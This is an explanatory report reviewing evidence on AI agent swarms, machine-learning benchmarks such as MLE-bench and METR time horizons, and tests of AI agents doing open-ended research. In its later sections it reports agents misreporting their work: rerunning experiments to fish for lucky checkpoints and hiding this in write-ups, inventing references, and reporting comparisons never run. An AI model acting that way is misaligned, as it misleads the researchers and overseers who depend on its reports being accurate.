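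Chai fitted the branching pattern to two real searches by AI systems, one for a way to train a language model and the other for a way to train an image generator. The simulated graphs match the real ones in how many parents each step has, how often merges join variants of the same parent, and how unevenly variants cluster around parents. The best recipe also lies at about the same depth. For the language model, it is 94% of the way down both graphs. For the image generator, it is 92% of the way down the real graph and 88% of the way down the simulated one.

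A single agent works through the graph one step at a time. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an agent runs out of steps it can do. Chai scores both on coverage, which is the share of steps completed, and on best score, which is the highest value among the completed steps.

A calculation from Chai's settings, separate from his simulated runs, gives a rough idea of how much a swarm can raise coverage. All the steps together take about 3,050 units of time. A chain from the baseline to the deepest layer takes 93.5 units, and adding agents can't shorten it because each step can start only after the previous one is finished. A swarm therefore can't finish the whole graph more than about 33 times as fast as one agent.

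Small teams stay far from that limit. Whenever an agent is idle, every available step is already in progress, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. If handing over work takes no time, N agents therefore need at most 93.5 + (3,050 − 93.5)/N units of time. Ten agents finish at least 7.8 times as fast as one (a λ of about 0.9), and a thousand finish about 32 times as fast (a λ of 0.5). Extrapolating from the λ of the ten-agent team would predict a speed-up of more than 400 for a thousand agents.

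The best score does not necessarily rise with coverage. About four fifths of the steps are in the first nine layers, where they take few resources, but the best recipe is usually near the bottom. A swarm can therefore complete most of the graph before it gets close to the best recipe. A single agent that followed one promising line down might find a better recipe despite covering less of the graph.

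Separate attempts can also produce a higher best score than cooperation. In Chai's model, independent attempts at the same task explore different graphs, and some graphs contain better recipes than others. On a scale where 1 is an excellent result, the best recipe in a typical graph is worth about 0.83. About one graph in six contains a recipe worth 0.95 or more, so a team that fully explores one graph has about a one-in-six chance of finding such a recipe. If four agents each fully explore their own graph, the chance that at least one finds such a recipe is 52%. With ten agents, it is 84%.

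But ten full explorations use ten times as many tokens as one. If ten agents had to share enough tokens for one full exploration, each could do about 305 units of work, or roughly three trips from the top of the graph to the bottom. Each would have to commit early to a few lines of research, and would often pick the wrong ones. Whether the agents should cooperate then depends on whether the laboratory is limited more by time or by tokens, and on how it measures results.

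These numbers are only as reliable as the settings used to produce them. Chai fitted parameters to just two searches, which is a small sample, and didn't fit how long each step takes. If every step took equally long, the limit on speed would be about 43 instead of 33. It is more certain that a limit exists than what its value is, because some experiments will always have to wait for others.

### Whether more agents solve harder problems

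In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they add little to intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He says gains in that ability often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether.

Naam compares the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He expresses each gain as a multiple of the improvement from one agent to ten. At a hundred agents, the measured gains are already far below the assumed ones. When he extends both curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude.

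A hypothetical test shows how the gains from adding agents can dwindle. Agents running the same model work separately on 100 problems, and a perfect checker recognises correct answers. On any attempt, an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 problems, a 5% chance on each of another 30, and no chance on the last 30.

| Agents | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 52 |
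| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

The first tenfold increase adds about 30 problems, the second 18, and the third almost nothing. In Naam's unit, going from one agent to a billion would add only 1.6. Over the same range, growth as N^0.5 would add about 14,600 units, and growth with the logarithm of N would add 9. So a modest disagreement about the shape of the curve at ten or a hundred agents leads to enormously different predictions at a billion.

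The same agents can also solve problems much faster. On a problem with a 5% chance of success per attempt, one agent needs 20 attempts on average. Ten agents need about 2.5 rounds of simultaneous attempts, so they finish eight times as fast. Adding agents can therefore save time even when it no longer leads to newly solved problems. Much of the apparent conflict between Ord and Naam may come from this difference. Ord's λ measures how well agents replace tokens, while Naam asks what the extra tokens or agents achieve.

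Ord concludes that λ is high enough to make an intelligence explosion more likely, while Naam thinks the models that predict one are based on far too high an estimate of what parallel agents contribute. Part of the disagreement is about whether AI research mostly needs improvements that a single agent would find eventually. If it does, finding them sooner is valuable because each improvement can help with the next. If it needs ideas that no agent would have alone, the last 30 problems in the invented test matter most, and only agents that learn from each other have a chance of solving them. Naam calls the question of conceptual breakthroughs the harder one.

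The experiments on team designs offer some support to each side. Kim and colleagues found that teams help less when a single agent is already good, which fits Naam's view. But AutoScientists kept improving a program on which a single agent made no progress, the kind of gain Naam doubts, though the team also used more tokens.

Naam also points to figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, that implies an exponent of about 0.1. But this is weak evidence about swarms, because the tokens include work other than running experiments, and a shortage of GPUs would limit the number of experiments however well the agents cooperated. The count also ignores quality, and better experiments could be worth more than extra ones.

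Swarms can also build large things that aren't good. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor had a swarm build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. λ depends on how people organise the agents, and Cursor has since tried to engineer its swarms more deliberately. Naam agrees that the returns may change and says he has less experimental data than he would like. His evidence is a good reason not to apply Ord's exponent to a million agents, but it is no safer to extend a flattening curve to a billion agents.

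### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The most famous success of a large swarm of agents is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. This question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents found the proof using a model OpenAI had not released. The proof passed verification in Lean, a proof-checking program.

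Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. The tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison uses for a similar estimate.

Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how much time the swarm might have saved. With a λ of 0.5, 10,000 agents count as 100, so one agent would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year. With a λ of 0.7, it would have needed more than six years. But these figures assume that one agent could have found the proof at all. The success doesn't show whether OpenAI's swarm did a year's work in four days or found something that no single agent would have found.

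A better model could also explain the success. OpenAI was using a new internal model and described a "step change" in its performance. A single copy of that model might have done far better than a swarm built on an older one. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, similarly wonders how much the limits of swarms matter while models keep improving.

OpenAI also had a hint, as it began on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Such a rumour makes a problem look solvable, and so worth millions of dollars in tokens, even though it contains no mathematics. The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on the problem with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says that neither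 its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It says data derived from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

Buckmaster and Alpöge, two experts working with AI assistants, made substantial progress without thousands of agents. They needed much more time, which is consistent with the view that swarms mainly speed up the work. But they contributed their own expertise, so their year of work is also a poor measure of what one agent could do.

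The choice of problems also affects how a swarm compares with a single agent. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens in total. More than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Judging a swarm only by its most famous result leaves out the tokens it used on other problems. A fair comparison would count the failures of both the swarm and the single agent.

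To isolate the effect of team size, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same set of problems with one agent, a hundred and 10,000, and repeat each run several times. Comparing runs with equal total tokens would show whether a team uses tokens better than a single agent, and comparing runs of equal length would show how much speed the team gains. The single agent would also need a much longer run, in which it could save notes and restart, to show whether it could eventually solve the same problems. Mathematics suits this test because Lean can check an answer with little compute. In machine-learning research, each added agent also needs GPU time to test its idea.

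## Scores on competitive machine-learning benchmarks

Kaggle is a website that hosts data-science contests. An organisation posts a dataset and a question, and hundreds or thousands of teams compete to predict answers that Kaggle keeps hidden. A program ranks the teams. Researchers can enter an agent in an old contest and see where it would have placed.

A benchmark is competitive if it has a fixed task, an automatic score, and human entries to rank against. Without the human entries, a score such as 0.98 bits per byte is hard to interpret, because readers don't know what skilled people achieve on the same task.

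### How a score becomes a medal

In a hypothetical contest, 1,500 teams predict which hospital patients will return within a month. Each team submits a probability for every patient in a test set. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned got a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

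In contests with at least 1,000 teams, Kaggle gives gold to the top ten teams plus 0.2% of the field, silver to the rest of the top 5%, and bronze to the rest of the top 10%. In a contest with 1,500 teams, gold goes down to 13th place, silver to 75th and bronze to 150th. If the teams in those places scored 0.941, 0.936 and 0.931, an agent that scored 0.934 would win bronze. An agent that scored 0.930 would win no medal, although it might have beaten almost 90% of the teams. Medals are easier to win in small contests, because with fewer than 250 teams the top 40% get at least bronze.

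Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest closes. In those cases, benchmark builders hold back part of the original training data as a new test and compare the agent's score on it with people's scores on the original test. The comparison is fair only if the two tests are about equally hard.

### MLE-bench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle contests. Agents had 24 hours and one mid-range GPU per contest. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of the contests.

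Many researchers now use only MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 of the easier contests. The same o1-preview agent won medals in about 34% of them. The most useful recent comparison is in *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for which a small model was trained for this kind of work and tested in October 2026 against much larger ones. Each agent had 12 hours, up to 3,000 steps, and an H200, a far more powerful GPU than the one used in 2024. Du and colleagues ran the models in their own harness and, for most models, also list a result from Claude Code or Codex.

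| Model | Medal rate, Du's harness | Medal rate, Claude Code or Codex | Gold medals, Du's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% | 59.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% | 45.5% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 63.6% | – | 40.9% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% | 24.2% |
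| Ornith-1.5-35B | 39.4% | 47.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (MLExpert before training) | 37.9% | 42.4% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads the first column by one medal, 17 to 16. Each of the larger models has only one run per harness, and GLM-5.3 leads with Claude Code or Codex. With only 22 contests, a medal rate of 77% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, if they are a sample of similar contests. So the top five are effectively tied. The comparison also omits Claude and Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra, so it can't identify the best system available.

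The improvement since 2024 is much too large to be noise. The newer agents had better hardware but half as much time. Kimi-K3 beat the median human score in 21 of the 22 contests and won gold in 14.

### Where the gains came from

MLExpert gives the clearest evidence that better models raise these scores, because Du and colleagues changed only the model's parameters. They started from Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its medal rate rose in three stages:

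1. **General practice.** The model learned to imitate recorded runs of coding and tool use. Its medal rate rose from 37.9% to 47.0%.
2. **Research practice.** It then imitated 636 runs by larger models on old Kaggle contests and on tasks built from scientific papers. If a Kaggle run got clearly worse after its best submission, Du and colleagues cut off the end, so that the student wouldn't learn to spoil good work. The rate reached 62.1%.
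3. **Reinforcement learning.** Finally the model ran its own experiments and received rewards for the results. The rate reached 72.7%.

The third stage had to work out which decisions deserved credit, because a 12-hour run that ends well probably still includes some bad ones. Du and colleagues therefore divided each run at every experimental result and gave one shared reward to the decisions made since the previous result. The reward was −1 for a crash caused by the model, −0.4 for a valid submission below the medal threshold, 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold. It rose by 0.2 if the score had improved since the last valid submission and fell by 0.2 if it had worsened. Two methods that took the more conventional approach of judging whole runs scored 56.1% and 60.6%. Both are slightly below the 62.1% that the model had before this stage, though the differences are within the noise.

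In a contest to identify birds from sound recordings, the model's first solution was nearly useless both with the third stage (scoring 0.58) and without it (0.60). The model then improved to 0.964 with the third stage and 0.88 without it. This suggests that the third stage taught the model to make much better use of the results of its attempts, rather than to start with a better idea.

Cai and colleagues found a similar effect with research tasks invented by a language model. GPT-5 attempted 555 of these tasks, and smaller models learned from its successful runs. On MLAgentBench, an older set of machine-learning tasks, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though the results varied a lot between repetitions. In both studies the small models learned mostly from larger ones. Training them this way makes a given level of skill much cheaper, but doesn't by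 itself raise the highest level.

More search also raises scores. In the original MLE-bench experiments, the share of contests in which the o1-preview agent won a medal doubled to 34.1% when it got eight attempts at each. But this figure includes every contest in which any of the eight attempts won a medal, and an agent that had to choose one attempt without seeing the hidden answers might choose the wrong one. Scores also depend on the harness. MiniMax M3 scored almost 14 points higher in Du's harness than in Codex, while Ornith scored about 8 points lower in Du's harness than in Claude Code.

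Teams have contributed less to the published scores. AutoScientists beat single agents on biomedical leaderboards, but mainly on three tasks. Du and colleagues didn't test teams. A single agent already wins medals in about three quarters of these contests, so a team has little room to show an advantage.

MLExpert's rewards came from medal thresholds in Kaggle contests, but its skill isn't limited to Kaggle. Du and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks that involve improving one component of an algorithm. It beat its starting model on ten of them, and the average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43 out of 1. They also used ten tasks from papers in the *Nature* family of journals, where the aim is to beat the published result. MLExpert beat that result by more than 10% on five tasks, compared with none for its starting model and seven for Kimi-K3. MLExpert had practised on similar tasks from other papers,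 so the *Nature* tasks weren't an entirely new kind of problem for it.

### RE-Bench

Kaggle entrants worked under very different conditions from an agent with a 12-hour limit. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) makes the comparison more equal by giving people and agents the same tasks, machines and time limits. Its seven environments are based on AI researchers' engineering work. In one, the goal is to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) without changing its output. In another, it is to predict good settings for a large training run from small experiments. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting code and 1 to a strong solution that an expert wrote beforehand.

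The human baseline came from 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents of 2024 could write and test code very quickly, but they gained little from extra time.

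METR later made RE-Bench part of a larger set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 public models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. These weren't the original seven environments, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they cover the same sort of work, and the human advantage of 2024 has mostly disappeared.

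METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured people and models working together, but the random assignment makes the result good evidence that the model caused the difference.

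### The NanoGPT speedrun and live contests

In a live contest, the best answer doesn't exist yet, so no model can have memorised it. The longest-running live contest in this field is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024. In its main track, entrants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 nats per token (about 4.7 bits) as quickly as possible. Human entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three in the first year. Each record comes with its code, so the next entrant can build on it.

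Zhao, Magka and colleagues turned this history into a test for agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). The agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Its score is

(t₁ − t) / (t₁ − t₂)

where t₁ is the old record, t₂ is the next human record and t is the agent's time. If people cut the record from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets it to 9, the agent has recovered half of the improvement. The agents of 2025 struggled with this, even when they received detailed hints about how the human improvement worked.

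About a year later, agents were setting new records. Prime Intellect's agents beat the best human entry in the speedrun's optimizer track by only 60 steps, or 2%. Karpathy's agent took 11% off the record on the nanochat leaderboard, which is also an ongoing contest. In both cases the agents started from work that people had published, as the human entrants did, but they couldn't have copied the improvements that put them ahead.

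In live contests, agents also compete against entrants who can use current methods. The bird contest in MLE-bench dates from 2013. MLExpert did well in it by fine-tuning a type of audio network introduced in 2021, which the human entrants couldn't have used. Its score is evidence that it can choose and adapt a modern method, but a medal against 2013 entrants doesn't mean it would win one against specialists today.

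### METR's time horizons

A medal rate can't rise above 100%, so it becomes uninformative once agents succeed at nearly everything. It also doesn't measure how large a project an agent can handle. METR's alternative is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it using RE-Bench, a collection of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks.

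METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

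P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on a 27-hour task, an 80% chance on a 6.75-hour task, and a one-in-three chance on a 54-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very different tasks. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

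The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026 the longest was about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, but by then METR's tasks had become too easy to measure horizons precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

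Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks. In November 2026 they reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase roughly tenfold per year.

The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took account of people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks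 to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

Harder tasks make this problem worse because people take so long to do them. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has mostly used estimates instead. So for the longest tasks, the horizon depends largely on experts' guesses about how long a person would need.

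The same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent doublings of the time horizon more impressive than earlier ones.

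### From scores to research ability

These results show that agents are very good at improving scores on metrics that someone else has chosen. Whether that makes them good researchers depends partly on how similar research is to a contest.

Contests have clear goals. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people assessed the work as a whole. Agents are particularly weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

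In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work using data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

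Some of that gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR's times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might need only a few minutes for a change that would take a newcomer half a day. But a company wants to replace the employee's time, so the shorter horizons are just as relevant under this explanation. It also means that an agent with better access to a project's history might improve quickly.

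Contests also provide fast feedback. An agent can test many ideas in 12 hours, whereas some questions about large models require a training run lasting weeks. Easily checked results also help developers train models through reinforcement learning, as they did with MLExpert. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Good benchmark results may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of research, since benchmarks measure the abilities that are easiest to train.

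Memorised solutions are a problem mainly for old Kaggle contests, because winners often publish their methods. Du and colleagues removed contests that overlap with MLE-bench from their training data, but the model they started from may already have been trained on text about those contests. In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested for memorisation by disguising the contest descriptions, and GPT-4o did about as well as before. This suggests that GPT-4o was not relying much on memorised solutions, but newer models have been trained on more text and may recognise a contest from its data alone. The speedrun records are better evidence that agents can find something new.

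The small scale of these benchmarks is harder to deal with, because testing agents at full scale would cost too much to do often. Every task in MLE-Bench Lite fits on one GPU, and the speedrun trains a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Some improvements carry over to larger models, as Karpathy's did when he doubled the number of layers, but the gap to a commercial model is much larger.

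Much of real machine-learning research resembles a competition, which is the best reply to these doubts. Researchers who want faster code measure its running time, and those who want a better training recipe compare validation losses. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time came from this sort of problem, inside a company and at full scale. Even when a goal is vague, a researcher can often turn part of it into a score and leave an agent to work on it overnight. If such work takes up most of a laboratory's time, agents could do most of the laboratory's work without choosing a research question.

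That argument is strong for engineering, where agents now compete with skilled people on equal terms, but weaker for the decisions surrounding it. When an agent finds a training method that saves 60 steps on a small model, somebody still has to decide whether to spend millions of dollars testing it on a large one, and none of these benchmarks measures how well an agent would make that decision.

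## Tests of open-ended research

Benchmarks supply the problem and the code that scores the answer. In open-ended research, the researcher has to choose the question, invent a method for answering it, and decide what the results mean. Skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste.

Open-ended work is hard to grade because no program can score all of it. Testers can compare an agent's result with a human discovery, or ask reviewers to judge the agent's paper. But peer review is inconsistent. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Developers can also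 submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that scored agents automatically but let them choose their own methods. The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human discovery that their models had never seen. SDPO lets a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong older method to improve on, and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, test them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

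Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also slowed training. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups made the research look much better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods came from. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check every result, which would take up some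 of the time the agents saved.

Results from newer models, released before Epoch had finished, are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the name, so its score is mainly evidence of memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The original Fable 5 didn't match the published score even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. A lack of ideas can't be the whole problem, since agents that had the right idea struggled to make it work.

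Epoch set a high bar, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have produced nothing as good. SDPO is also only one discovery. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score may understate what the model could do. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

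### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the original authors grade the resulting papers, instead of using an automatic score. One question was how to separate a language model's personality traits and control them by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect, before anyone knows the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

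The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for GPUs, and full internet access. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

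The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into problems. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The original authors also criticised the hand-picked or artificial data, the lack of a significant new contribution, and prose so full of qualifications that they could hardly tell what the agents had done.

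The agents could send drafts to a reviewer agent, which pointed out many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Both used less than half of their model budget.

A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in a different way. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas Opus had relied mostly on artificial changes, but like Opus it made no new contribution.

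Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But the faults the graders found are specific, and the reviewer agent, which had no rival paper, found many of them too. Time is a more serious concern, since the original authors had months and used far more GPU time. But agents that leave half their budget unused probably wouldn't have used extra weeks well.

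### Reviewing the code as well as the paper

Agents have even more freedom in ResearchArena, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* The researchers gave the agents only a topic, such as computer vision or compiler optimisation, and brief guidelines. The coding agents Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

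An AI reviewer first read only the manuscripts. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected and accepted human papers at ICLR, another leading conference. But those two averages were only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers' averages for the same papers were 1.52 points apart. Because the AI reviewer barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones, its scores are weak evidence of a paper's quality.

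The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Claude Code's average fell to 4.60, Codex's from 4.93 to 4.51, and Kimi Code's from 4.24 to 3.38. Zhang and colleagues also inspected every paper and its files themselves, and found these problems:

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
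| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Codex reported its work the most honestly, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper and often called its work a pilot study. Claude Code planned 11 per paper. Kimi Code planned 13 but spent the least time on the work, and it sometimes reported comparisons it had never run. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

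To find out whether the agents needed better hardware, the researchers had Codex repeat the eight GPU-heavy topics on H100s, which are much faster than the original GPUs. Its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers conclude that computing power wasn't the bottleneck, which fits the unspent budgets in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But they tested only Codex, which plans the fewest experiments and so has the least use for faster GPUs.

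By contrast, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that papers by The AI Scientist improved as the system used more computing power. But an automated reviewer judged the papers, so the extra computing power may have improved the research or only made the papers look better.

### Papers that passed peer review

The AI Scientist also produced the best-known AI-written paper to satisfy human reviewers. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. People had selected the most promising outputs at each stage but hadn't changed them. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

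The accepted paper showed that an AI system could carry a project from idea to finished paper and pass blind review. It didn't show that the research was unusually good, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has an independent 70% chance, at least one will be accepted about 97% of the time. The workshop also specialised in negative results, which suited the accepted paper. The developers themselves judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

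Sakana AI's newer system, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), is designed to make the research more rigorous. One agent writes down a testable hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements before another agent runs any experiments. The system later removes parts of the winning method to see which ones matter, and a separate agent checks the claims in the resulting paper against the data. These steps target faults like the ones in ResearchArena.

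A development version of the system helped produce a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted as a talk. The paper is about training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change. People chose the subject and the benchmarks and wrote the first requirements, including a ban on hidden backpropagation. The system invented a way to extend the method from two categories to many.

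People then checked the code, figures and references. Before submission, they cut 11% of the text and added 18%. They changed the system's claim that its method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that the two perform on par, and added a missing reference to the work that had introduced the method. The paper is good evidence that such a system can help researchers, but people still supplied much of the judgment.

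The Agentic Scientist, running on Claude, had more independence in a project on Doc-to-LoRA. This method turns a document into small changes to a language model's parameters, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the document. Doc-to-LoRA splits long documents into chunks, and the model mixed up facts when the changes from several chunks were combined. The Agentic Scientist redesigned the network and tried new training objectives, but accuracy stayed at or below 51.7%. It then made the combination depend on the question, so that the relevant chunk counted most. Accuracy rose to 90.8%, and further changes to the text preparation raised it to 98.0%.

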